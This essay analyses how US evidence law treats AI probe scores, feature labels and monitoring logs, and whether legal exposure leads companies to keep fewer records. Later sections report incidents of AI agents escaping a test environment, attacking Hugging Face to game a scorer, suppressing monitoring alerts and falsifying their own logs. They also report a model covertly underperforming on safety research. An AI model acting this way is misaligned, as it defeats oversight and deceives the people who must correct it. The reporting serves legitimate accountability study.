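In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states considered a Google Earth image with a marker showing where border agents had arrested a man. The court held that a marker placed and labelled automatically by the program is not hearsay, and added that one placed and labelled by a person would be.

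The clinic's log contains both kinds of material. No person asserted the score of 0.62. But if an engineer chose the label "antidepressant medication", the label is a person's assertion about what the feature detects. The same argument applies, to a lesser extent, to "user distress", since somebody named the probe.

A generated description reads like a witness's statement, but a model wrote it. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the committee that drafts these rules considers the hearsay rule "likely to be inapplicable" to AI output, because nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, draws the opposite conclusion from the comparison with human witnesses. According to the abstract reproduced by Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to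 AI statements and use the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit. His proposal would exclude the clinic's description unless an exception applied. Under current law, the better objections to it are unfair prejudice and unreliability.

Under Rule 801(d)(2), an employee's statement about a matter within their job is not hearsay when offered against their employer. The patient could therefore use the provider's label against the provider. The rule would not let the provider introduce its own label, and it might not let the patient use the label against the clinic, which did not employ the engineer.

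### The business-records exception

A party that needs a hearsay exception would probably turn to Rule 803(6), which admits certain business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information, at about the time of the event. The business must have kept such records as a regular practice. The other side can still defeat the exception by showing that the source or method is untrustworthy.

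A feature record written automatically during every conversation meets most of these conditions. The engineer's label meets them less easily, because the engineer wrote it before the conversation and knew nothing about the patient. A court could treat the label as part of a routine classification system, or require testimony about how the engineer chose it.

Records made for a lawsuit are harder to admit as business records. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the US Supreme Court refused to treat a railway engineer's account of an accident as a routine business record because the railway used such reports mainly in litigation. A description that the provider generates after receiving the patient's complaint would face the same objection. Even a routine description might fail the trustworthiness test if the provider warns in its own documentation that such descriptions can contain made-up details.

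### When the patient needs an expert

An engineer who maintains the system could testify that it logged a flag and sent it to the clinic. Interpreting the score as evidence of the patient's mental state probably requires an expert. Under Rule 702, the party offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods reliably applied to the case.

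The leading decision, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), directs judges to consider:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so;
- whether other specialists have reviewed it;
- its known or potential error rate;
- the standards that control its use;
- how widely the relevant specialists accept it.

A probe with published error rates has a reasonable chance of being admitted if those rates come from tests on conversations like the disputed one. A generated description is harder to defend because one sentence can contain several claims, some right and some wrong, and there may be no error rate for the claim in dispute.

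In criminal cases, Rule 704(b) forbids an expert to say whether the defendant had the mental state that the crime requires. A prosecutor who obtained a "harmful intent" score therefore could not have an expert tell the jury that it proves the user intended a cyberattack.

### What happened to proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on AI, but it is less clear what happens when someone who knows nothing about the system reads out its answer. The proposed Rule 707 would have closed this gap by applying Rule 702's tests to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert (Zierman, 2026, *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707*).

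The proposal has stalled. It drew testimony at two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Williams (2026) reports in *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* that the Justice Department believed Rule 702 already covered AI evidence. Others worried that the rule would help parties avoid calling experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

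In May 2026 the committee redrafted proposed Rule 707 but decided not to seek further comment yet. The judiciary's Standing Committee sent it back for more study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary (LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even in May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

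The redraft still suggests what a careful judge might ask. It covers AI systems that make predictions for purposes set by people, which describes a probe well. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether the developer validated the system in similar circumstances, whether outsiders have evaluated it, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. A provider that has deleted version 3 of its distress probe would struggle to show that anyone can reproduce that version's output.

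### How often a flag is right

Most of a probe's alerts can be false even if it detects nearly all misuse. The best published figures are for Reflection AI's cyberattack probe. Alfano and colleagues report that it detected 93.1% of harmful segments in their test sessions, at a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate set.

Suppose a provider monitors 100,000 sessions and one in 1,000 is harmful. The detection rate applies to segments, but for simplicity treat it as the rate for whole sessions. The probe then raises

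0.931 × 100 ≈ 93 correct flags

0.05 × 99,900 ≈ 4,995 false flags

and the share of flags that are correct is

93 / (93 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%.

More than 98 of every 100 flagged users would have done nothing harmful. A juror who hears that the probe "detects 93% of attacks" could easily conclude that a flagged user is 93% likely to be an attacker. This risk is a good reason for a judge to require someone to explain the arithmetic, or to exclude the flag if nobody can.

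The result depends heavily on which harmless sessions the probe sees.

| Harmless sessions | Share flagged | Share of all flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| The target used to set the threshold | 5% | 1.8% |
| The main test set | 5.44% | 1.7% |
| 3,217 coding sessions from another dataset | 0.56% | 14% |

The main test set contained many security tasks that look like attacks, so ordinary customers would probably cause fewer false alarms. The probe also performed differently on single requests in an outside test, where at the same setting it caught 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.73% of harmless ones. An expert would therefore have to say which population the disputed conversation belongs to before quoting any error rate.

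The flag is still relevant under Rule 401. It multiplies the odds that a session is harmful by 0.931 / 0.05, or about 19. If other evidence made harm as likely as not, the flag would raise the probability to 95%. But this calculation assumes that the flag adds independent information. The probe uses activations computed from the same conversation that the jurors can read, so a lawyer who presents the transcript and the flag as two separate pieces of evidence may be counting the same evidence twice.

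Another AI system labeled which test segments were harmful, and Alfano and colleagues left out segments on which its answers remained uncertain. The 93.1% figure therefore measures agreement with an AI judge on the clearer cases, and a disputed conversation in a lawsuit may well be one of the unclear ones.

The distress probe in the clinic example is hypothetical, so there are no comparable figures for it, and the cyberattack results do not show how well it would work. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did not generalize well to long ones, although better designs and more varied training helped. If the provider had tested its distress probe only on short, invented chats, the clinic could fairly object to its use on months of a real patient's messages.

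### Whether labels and descriptions match the computation

Feature labels and generated descriptions may also not match what the model actually did. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for individual units in an older model, GPT-2 XL. It checked whether each unit responded to the texts its explanation described, and whether changing the unit affected how the model handled the concept. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates, and changing the units they described had little or no effect on how the model handled the concept. The study tested single units rather than sparse autoencoder features, which researchers developed partly to get cleaner concepts, so the result is a reason to test the clinic's labels but does not show that they are wrong.

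Descriptions of whole activations have a different weakness. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li and colleagues found that the models that write them could do well on common tests by using the input text, without access to the activations. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge rather than that of the model under study. The phrase "without telling the doctor" could have come from the describing model if it had seen many stories about patients who secretly stop treatment.

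An expert who wants to prove what the model computed should therefore test the feature as well as report its label. The expert could rerun the conversation with the "ending treatment" feature suppressed and see whether the answer changes. If the assistant no longer tells the patient that it is fine to quit, this suggests that the feature contributed to the advice, but it isn't evidence of what the patient intended.

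The transcript is nearly always better evidence of the patient's intentions than the logged states. The clinic can use the patient's messages against the patient because they are an opposing party's statements, and jurors can judge the words without trusting a probe.

### What the company knew

Using the flag to prove knowledge avoids most of these difficulties. The patient would argue that the clinic received an alert and should have checked, and that argument does not depend on the patient's actual mood. The alert would not be hearsay, even if a person had written it, because the patient would not be offering it to prove that it was correct.

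The patient still has to show that someone at the clinic knew about the alert. Furman gives the example of a statement offered to prove a person's state of mind, which matters only if that person heard it. A log showing that a nurse opened the flag at 09:16 would establish that knowledge, but a score that stayed on the provider's computers would not do so by itself.

The clinic could reply that it ignored the flag because nearly all flags are false. This is a reasonable argument against actual knowledge of the patient's distress, but a weaker defence to negligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by its size, L. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

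B < P × L.

Suppose, using invented figures, that only 1.8% of distress flags are correct, each check by a nurse costs $5, and ignoring a correct flag causes $20,000 of harm on average. The expected harm from ignoring a flag is 0.018 × $20,000 = $360, far more than the $5 cost of checking it. The clinic could therefore be negligent for ignoring a flag even if the flag was probably wrong.

If the clinic starts telephoning every flagged patient after the injury, Rule 407 generally prevents the patient from using that improvement to prove negligence.

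### An alert that nobody read

American law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their jobs, and treats software as a tool rather than an employee. A flag that no employee has read therefore probably doesn't give the company actual knowledge, although no court decision appears to settle this for AI monitoring.

The US Supreme Court's decision in *Intel v. Sulyma* (2020) gives some support. An employee had received documents about his pension investments but said he did not remember reading them. The court held that receiving the documents did not by itself give him "actual knowledge" of their contents. It was interpreting one pension statute, however, and another court might expect more of a company that built an alert system than of an employee who did not read documents sent to him.

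Many claims require less than actual knowledge. In negligence, the patient can argue that the clinic *should* have known.

| What happened to the flag | Did the clinic actually know? | Should it have known? |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse opened it | It knew about the alert | Yes |
| It sat unread in a nurse's inbox | Doubtful | Probably, if the nurse's job was to read it |
| Software restricted the account, and no person saw why | Doubtful | Probably, because the clinic had chosen how to respond to alerts |
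| It sat in a log that nobody was assigned to read | Probably not | Only if a reasonable clinic would have assigned someone |
| Managers suspected serious harm and stopped the alerts to avoid confirming it | A court may treat this as knowledge | Yes |

The last row describes wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court required both a belief that a fact was highly probable and deliberate action to avoid learning it, so carelessness is not enough.

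The litigation over Target's 2013 data breach shows how ignored alerts can support a negligence claim. Banks alleged that the retailer had disabled a security feature and failed to heed warning signs as hackers stole its customers' card details. In 2014 a federal court in Minnesota let the negligence claim continue. The court was ruling on allegations and did not decide what Target knew.

Courts disagree about whether a company's knowledge can be the sum of what its employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add up the bank's employees' knowledge in this way. In 2010, another appeals court rejected this approach as a way to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims to the government. If an engineer knew that the distress probe was reliable and a nurse knew only that account 40718 had a flag, a court would have to decide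 whether the two facts together amounted to knowledge that a patient was in danger. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, by contrast, the families allege that a safety team reviewed the alert.

### What a record could do for a defendant

A log can also help the clinic. A flag at 09:14 and a nurse's call at 09:20 would show that the clinic responded quickly. If the probe scored the conversation at only 0.08, the clinic could argue that its system gave it no warning, though the patient could answer that the probe was badly designed.

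To rely on a missing flag as evidence, the clinic would have to show that the probe was running and that the software saved every alert.

A logged record can help a defendant even if it is wrong. Suppose a provider blocks a security researcher whom its probe mistook for an attacker, and the researcher sues. The flag could show that the provider had a reason for the block and did not act out of malice. If the provider also argues that the researcher was an attacker, it has to defend the probe's accuracy, and the researcher can ask for the probe's validation tests and false-alarm rates.

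### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Knowledge and safeguards are central to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026. The suit concerns a July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the complaint, California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

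In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and alleges that OpenAI overlooked obvious signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, while publicly disclosing only 27.

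These are allegations. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. It wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayments, surrendered profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

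News reports of the complaint do not mention activations or probe scores. If OpenAI stored such readings from the escaped agents, the state could use them without proving that a "deception" label correctly described a model's motives. An alert that reached staff before July would support the claim that OpenAI knew of the danger. OpenAI could use the same log to show that its monitors raised no alert, or so many false ones that the important one did not stand out.

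An absence of alerts might prove little in this case. The complaint cites OpenAI's own report in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI would need to show that its monitors were working at the time.

The case is in San Francisco Superior Court, so California's Evidence Code applies instead of the federal rules. California and federal law are similar on machine output. In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), the California Supreme Court held that photographs and data recorded automatically by a red-light camera were not hearsay, because no person had made a statement.

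## Does legal exposure make companies record less?

Legal exposure has led at least one large technology company to keep fewer records. In 2008 Google set its employees' chats to disappear by default, and its chief lawyer warned staff that opponents in lawsuits could demand what they wrote. It is much less clear whether AI companies avoid logging probe scores or activations for the same reason. None appears to have said publicly that it does, and some have published damaging findings from records they chose to keep.

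### The argument for recording less

The argument has five steps.

1. An opponent in a lawsuit can demand stored records.
2. Those records can help to prove that the company knew about a danger.
3. Courts usually cannot punish a company for records it never made.
4. A cautious company therefore records less.
5. People who investigate failures then have less to work with.

Opponents in a lawsuit can demand stored records, as when OpenAI had to hand over 20 million chats. Recent verdicts against Meta show how costly internal records can be. The trial in New Mexico's lawsuit over harm to children covered a large amount of Meta's internal correspondence and child-safety reports, according to PBS. The jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation, and it set penalties of $375 million (Newsday, 2026). A judge later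 ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to remedy the harm (Gil, *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). In Los Angeles, a young woman's lawyers showed jurors documents in which Meta's executives discussed attracting children and teenagers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

AI companies may face even greater legal exposure. Olson (2026), in *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, notes that AI companies lack the legal protections that shielded web platforms for decades.

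Rule 37(e), the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, covers only information that a company had and should have kept, so it doesn't apply to records that a company never made. This could give companies a reason to record less, but they may not do so, because logs are also useful to them.

### When deleting the log is cheaper

Suppose a provider runs its distress probe in any case and has to decide only whether to save the scores. Let b be the yearly value of the saved scores to the provider, whose engineers can search them for missed warnings. Let c be the yearly cost of securing the log and answering requests for it. L₁ is the expected yearly legal cost with the log and L₀ the expected cost without it, each calculated as the chance of a lawsuit times the average payout. A provider that cares only about money keeps the log if

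b − c > L₁ − L₀

In this invented example, the chance of a lawsuit is 5% a year whether or not the provider keeps the log. The average payout is $12 million with the log, because the scores can prove that the provider had a warning, and $4 million without it.

| | Keep the scores | Delete the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the provider | $300,000 | $0 |
| Running cost | −$20,000 | $0 |
| Expected legal cost | −$600,000 | −$200,000 |
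| Total | −$320,000 | −$200,000 |

Deleting the scores saves the provider $120,000 a year. But suppose the log would also prevent $500,000 of harm to patients that would never lead to a lawsuit. The provider has no financial reason to count that benefit, so it deletes a log that costs $20,000 to run and is worth $800,000 to the provider and patients together.

A legal presumption against companies without records could reverse the choice. Suppose judges presumed that missing scores were unfavourable, and the average payout without a log rose to $9 million. L₀ would then be $450,000, and keeping the log would be cheaper by $130,000. With these figures, keeping the log becomes cheaper once the average payout without one exceeds $6.4 million. The EU's new product liability rules contain presumptions of defect, but the one for withheld evidence probably would not cover scores that nobody saved.

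The log could also prevent lawsuits if engineers used it to find and fix missed warnings. If this cut the chance of a lawsuit from 5% to 3%, L₁ would fall to $360,000, and keeping the log would be $120,000 cheaper than not keeping it, even without a presumption. A company that stores alerts but never studies them takes on the legal risk but gains little from the log.

### Google's disappearing chats

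Google is the best-documented example of legal exposure reducing records. The Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' Closing Statement* in the federal search case reproduces part of a 2008 memo from Kent Walker, Google's chief lawyer. Walker mentioned the company's "significant legal and regulatory matters" and warned that "anything you write can become subject to review in legal discovery". He then announced that chats would be "off the record" by default, to avoid keeping them inadvertently. Sundar Pichai testified that he knew about the default when he became chief executive and had not considered changing it.

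Google also trained employees to add a lawyer to emails on sensitive subjects and to avoid terms such as "market share" and "dominance", according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*. Judge Amit Mehta wrote in August 2024 that Google had "trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". He imposed no sanction for the missing chats, because he could find Google liable for monopolisation without presuming anything about their contents, but he warned that the company "may not be so lucky" in the next case.

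In the case brought by Epic Games, Judge James Donato found that Google wilfully failed to preserve chats. In a later order (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), he described a "widespread understanding" inside Google that employees should discuss sensitive topics in ways that evaded preservation. A group of states made similar allegations in January 2025. According to *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, they cited training in which Google called an off-the-record chat better than an email because Google did not retain it.

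A serious threat of sanctions appears to have changed Google's behaviour. The Justice Department (2023) argued in its sanctions motion that Google should have suspended automatic deletion in mid-2019, when it reasonably expected the lawsuit. In a later filing, the department said that Google had finally stopped just before that motion. This account of the timing comes from Google's opponent, but it fits the calculation above, in which harsher consequences for having no records make a company better off keeping them.

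The comparison with probe scores is imperfect. Google lost little by deleting office chats, since most are of little use after a day, but a provider that deletes its monitoring scores loses a way to find faults in its own product. Although Google also develops AI models, none of this evidence concerns records of what those models compute.

### Meta's research on children

Meta's case is closer to safety monitoring because it concerns research into whether products hurt people, though much of the evidence is allegation. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research on teenagers' mental health. Six current and former researchers allege that Meta's lawyers then began to screen, edit and sometimes veto studies of its virtual reality products in order to "establish plausible deniability" (AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025)).

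One of them, Jason Sattizahn, worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, described surveys in which 44% of virtual reality users reported harm within the previous three weeks. He alleges that Meta then removed questions about psychological harm because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. He also alleges that Meta:

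- ordered him to erase evidence that children in Germany had faced demands for sex acts;
- had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them.

A second witness, Cayce Savage, said Meta had told her not to study the kinds of harm children experienced, according to WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms*. In a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office, senators quoted guidance that barred researchers from asking teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image.

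Four internal Meta documents provide firmer evidence. They date from November 2022 to July 2023, when the company already faced lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. According to Judge Yvonne Williams in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, researchers had written to each other about advice from their lawyers, who had told them to remove findings on teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them. The lawyers had also tried to block or redesign other research because of the litigation. Meta did not dispute the accuracy of the messages.

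Williams ruled in October 2025 that Meta could not withhold the documents as privileged. She applied the crime-fraud exception, under which privilege does not protect communications that further a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. She found probable cause of such misconduct but did not decide whether Meta had committed it. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*).

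Two California courts examined the same documents in January 2026, and both reached the opposite result. Field (2026) reports the federal decision in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, quotes from both decisions. The federal judge found no showing that Meta had destroyed the research, because the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The state judge held that advice about the direction of future research is privileged as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

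The courts still disagree. In June a federal magistrate judge again rejected the crime-fraud argument but ordered Meta to produce more versions of a disputed slide deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). In July the District of Columbia's highest court refused to overturn Williams's order (MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026)). It held only that she had made no "clear and indisputable" error (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026)), so it did not fully endorse her reasoning.

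The state judge's reasoning matters most for internal-state records. By inference, if a lawyer advised a provider not to start saving distress scores, that advice would probably stay confidential in California. An opponent could still point out that the provider saved no scores, but might never learn why.

The table separates what documents or court findings establish from what remains alleged.

| Conduct | Status |
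|---|---|
| Google made chats disappear by default, with lawsuits in mind | Documented in its 2008 memo |
| Google failed to preserve chats during litigation | Found by two federal judges |
| Meta's lawyers advised researchers to remove or limit findings | Documented in the researchers' messages |
| Meta dropped survey questions because the answers were risky to know | Alleged by a former researcher |
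| Meta destroyed research findings | Alleged by former employees; Meta denies it |

### Environmental audits and medical errors

The Google and Meta cases each concern one company, so they cannot show how often legal exposure has this effect. Researchers have made broader comparisons in environmental law. From 1993, many American states passed laws that kept companies' environmental audits out of court or reduced penalties for self-reported violations. Supporters argued that companies would otherwise avoid looking for violations. In 1998 the National Conference of State Legislatures compared manufacturing plants in states with and without such laws and found no clear effect on how much they audited.

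Protection from penalties may matter more than secrecy. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that plants were more likely to report their own violations to the federal Environmental Protection Agency if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported, or if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. But Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that the violations companies reported were typically minor compared with those the agency discovered. An AI company protected from penalties might likewise report trivial false alarms more readily than serious failures.

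Hospitals face a similar choice when a patient is hurt. Gallagher and colleagues (2006) surveyed 2,637 doctors in the United States and in Canada, where malpractice lawsuits are less common. Doctors in the two countries reported similar attitudes towards telling patients about errors and similar experience of doing so. This counts against the idea that fear of lawsuits is the main reason doctors stay silent, though doctors may describe themselves as more open than they are.

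Openness may even reduce legal costs. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began to investigate errors, admit them to patients and offer compensation, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 (Kachalia and colleagues, 2010). The study had no control group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of the period. A 2018 study of four Massachusetts hospitals did use comparison hospitals. Some of the four improved on measures such as new claims and legal defence costs, and none did worse.

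Records can also be missing for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general found that hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. In most of the unreported cases, staff had not realised they should report the event. An automatic probe log avoids this problem because no employee has to decide whether to record an event.

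### What AI companies have done

OpenAI and Anthropic have offered business customers zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep the customer's prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI said that the 2025 order to preserve deleted chats did not affect these customers, because the company had nothing of theirs to preserve.

Zero-retention contracts are weak evidence that providers keep less data to avoid lawsuits. Banks and hospitals have other reasons, including privacy law, to keep their data off a supplier's servers. Anthropic's 2025 terms also let it keep safety classifier results for zero-retention customers, so a record of its monitoring could remain after the text was gone. A provider worried mainly about proof of what it knew would have more reason to delete those results than the text.

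Anthropic keeps classification scores for up to seven years, and in 2025 it adopted a five-year retention period for consumers who let it train on their chats. Companies evidently keep data they find valuable despite the legal risk.

Ordinary legal advice could discourage written records even without a special policy on AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says lawyers routinely warn companies about documents that employees create. It cites a guide, *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*, which cautions employees against writing conclusions such as "this is negligence", even in notes. Logged labels such as "deception" or "user is distressed" could worry the same lawyers, because software would write them thousands of times a day without anyone reviewing the wording.

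Yet AI companies have published findings that opponents could use against them. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In one case a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

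In November OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented coding work as safety research, and about 16% when it presented matched work as capabilities research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. OpenAI could compare the two conditions only because it had recorded the model's work in both.

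These publications show that companies still record and publish some information that is harmful to them, despite legal exposure. They cannot show how much companies chose not to record, because such choices leave little trace. Companies may also have more reason to disclose incidents that outsiders could discover anyway.

Legal exposure might affect publication more than recording. If the allegations in California's lawsuit are correct, OpenAI knew about dozens of incidents that it did not make public. The state also used OpenAI's own October report, which gives other companies a reason to be cautious about publishing.

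### What OpenAI's transcripts revealed

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what people can learn when a company keeps detailed records. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of its agents' work, including the agents' raw chain of thought.

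The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into programs and retrieve secret codes. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that one agent concluded it could not solve its task legitimately. On 8 July it set up an unauthorised message board in a shared software cache. More than 50 agents posted there within a few hours, and they soon worked out how the test generated its codes.

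The chain of thought helped the investigators understand why about 700 agents then joined the attack. Most commonly, agents wanted to learn how to trick the test's automatic scorer, which they mistakenly believed would fail them for obvious cheating. Others wanted answers to particular tasks, or passwords and shared computing resources. Hugging Face's server logs could have shown an intrusion, but probably not the agents' reasons for it.

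The records also showed that agents had tried to falsify them. In more than 96 transcripts, agents made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. The cases Greenblatt and colleagues saw were all tests of the method and were easy to notice. Agents also altered some action logs they could reach, but the transcripts came from a different source, and the investigators saw no successful edits to that source in the transcripts they had. If OpenAI had kept only the logs the agents could edit, the investigators would have had much less reason to trust the records.

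The account is incomplete even with this access. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July, but agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The agreement with OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. According to The Decoder, METR urged AI companies after the attack to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers.

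The evidence in this investigation was text, with no internal-state records. Activations might have helped to test whether the agents' written reasons matched what influenced their behaviour. OpenAI could still compute many of them if it has kept the full text and the same model. Recovering text from activations is much harder, so a company that deletes its text and keeps only a few scores destroys more evidence than one that keeps its text but never saves activations. Short retention of transcripts is therefore a greater concern for oversight than the absence of activation logs.

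### Pressure to keep watching

Other parts of the law discourage companies from knowing too little. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had no working radio receivers, missed weather warnings, and lost their barges in a storm. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable even though most tug companies did not supply receivers. By analogy, a clinic could be negligent for running a medication assistant without a way to detect patients in danger, even if its competitors had none either.

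This rule gives companies a stronger reason to detect danger than to store evidence of it. A distress probe, for example, can alert a nurse without saving a score. Company law, however, gives companies a reason to keep some records. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's highest court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice cream company after contaminated products killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors need reports and minutes to show that they oversaw a serious risk, and opponents may later demand those records.

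Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat a company that deliberately avoided learning a fact as if it knew that fact. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company bought a deep fryer in Hong Kong that had no American patent markings because it was made for foreign markets. The company copied everything except the cosmetic features, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court treated the company as knowing that it was inducing others to infringe a patent.

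Because the doctrine requires a strong suspicion and deliberate avoidance, it does not cover a provider that never thought of saving distress scores. The case would be much stronger if engineers reported that flagged patients were being hurt, and managers then stopped saving flags so that nobody could count the injuries. An opponent would still have to prove what the managers believed, probably from emails or testimony, so the doctrine works poorly against a company that decided early and quietly to record nothing.

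Insurers could also influence how much companies record. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from business policies. An insurer that does cover a medical assistant might require a log to investigate claims, but it might also fear what the log could be used to prove. Customers have conflicting demands too, since a hospital may want an audit trail for its own patients but refuse to let the provider keep their messages.

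### Clinics and other deployers

A deployer usually gains less from a log than a provider does. The provider can use the scores to improve a product for thousands of customers, while a deployer such as a clinic sees only its own patients and may have no one on staff who can interpret a probe. Suppose the scores are worth $10,000 a year to the clinic and cost $4,000 a year to keep. If the chance of a lawsuit is 0.5% a year and the log raises the average payout from $1 million to $2 million, the log adds $5,000 a year in expected legal costs. On average, the clinic is still $1,000 a year better off keeping the log. But a small clinic that could not survive a $2 million judgment might reasonably delete it.

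The clinic can also leave the scores with the provider, much as Meta allegedly had contractors hold reports of harm. This would not help the clinic much if its nurses received the alerts, because they would know about the alerts wherever the scores were stored. It might help if only the provider saw the scores, unless the clinic suspected a problem and deliberately chose not to look.

Deleting records can deprive a person of evidence whether or not the aim is to avoid lawsuits. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a visa applicant challenged a refusal that involved Chinook, a tool that displays applicants' information to immigration officers. According to Cen and colleagues, Canadian authorities deleted Chinook's spreadsheets every day, so the applicant could not examine what the officer had seen. The court also refused access to the officer's working notes, which it considered irrelevant. The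 researchers do not report that the authorities deleted the spreadsheets to avoid lawsuits.

Clinics have less freedom than most deployers to limit what they record, because they generally have to keep medical records. If a nurse calls a patient about a distress flag, the call will normally appear in the patient's file even if the score has been deleted. A shop that uses the same model to answer customers has no comparable duty. If it also has a zero-retention contract, a serious failure might leave no record except the customer's own copy of the chat.

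## Which rules or designs would protect the records and the people in them?

A law could keep a company's analysis of its own failures confidential while leaving the underlying records open to courts and patients. American laws on medical errors and flight safety work roughly this way, though Congress did not write them for AI monitoring. Storage design matters as much as law, because no statute can give the patient in the sertraline example a score that nobody saved. The statutes described here are settled law, but how they would apply to the clinic's log is an inference.

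| Law | What it protects | From whom | What an injured person can still get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act (2005) | Error reports and analyses prepared for an outside safety organization | Courts, disciplinary bodies and the public | Medical records, and anything the hospital keeps separately |
| Cockpit recording rules (49 U.S.C. § 1154) | Voice and video recordings | Opponents in lawsuits | The published transcript, and the recording if a fair trial requires it |
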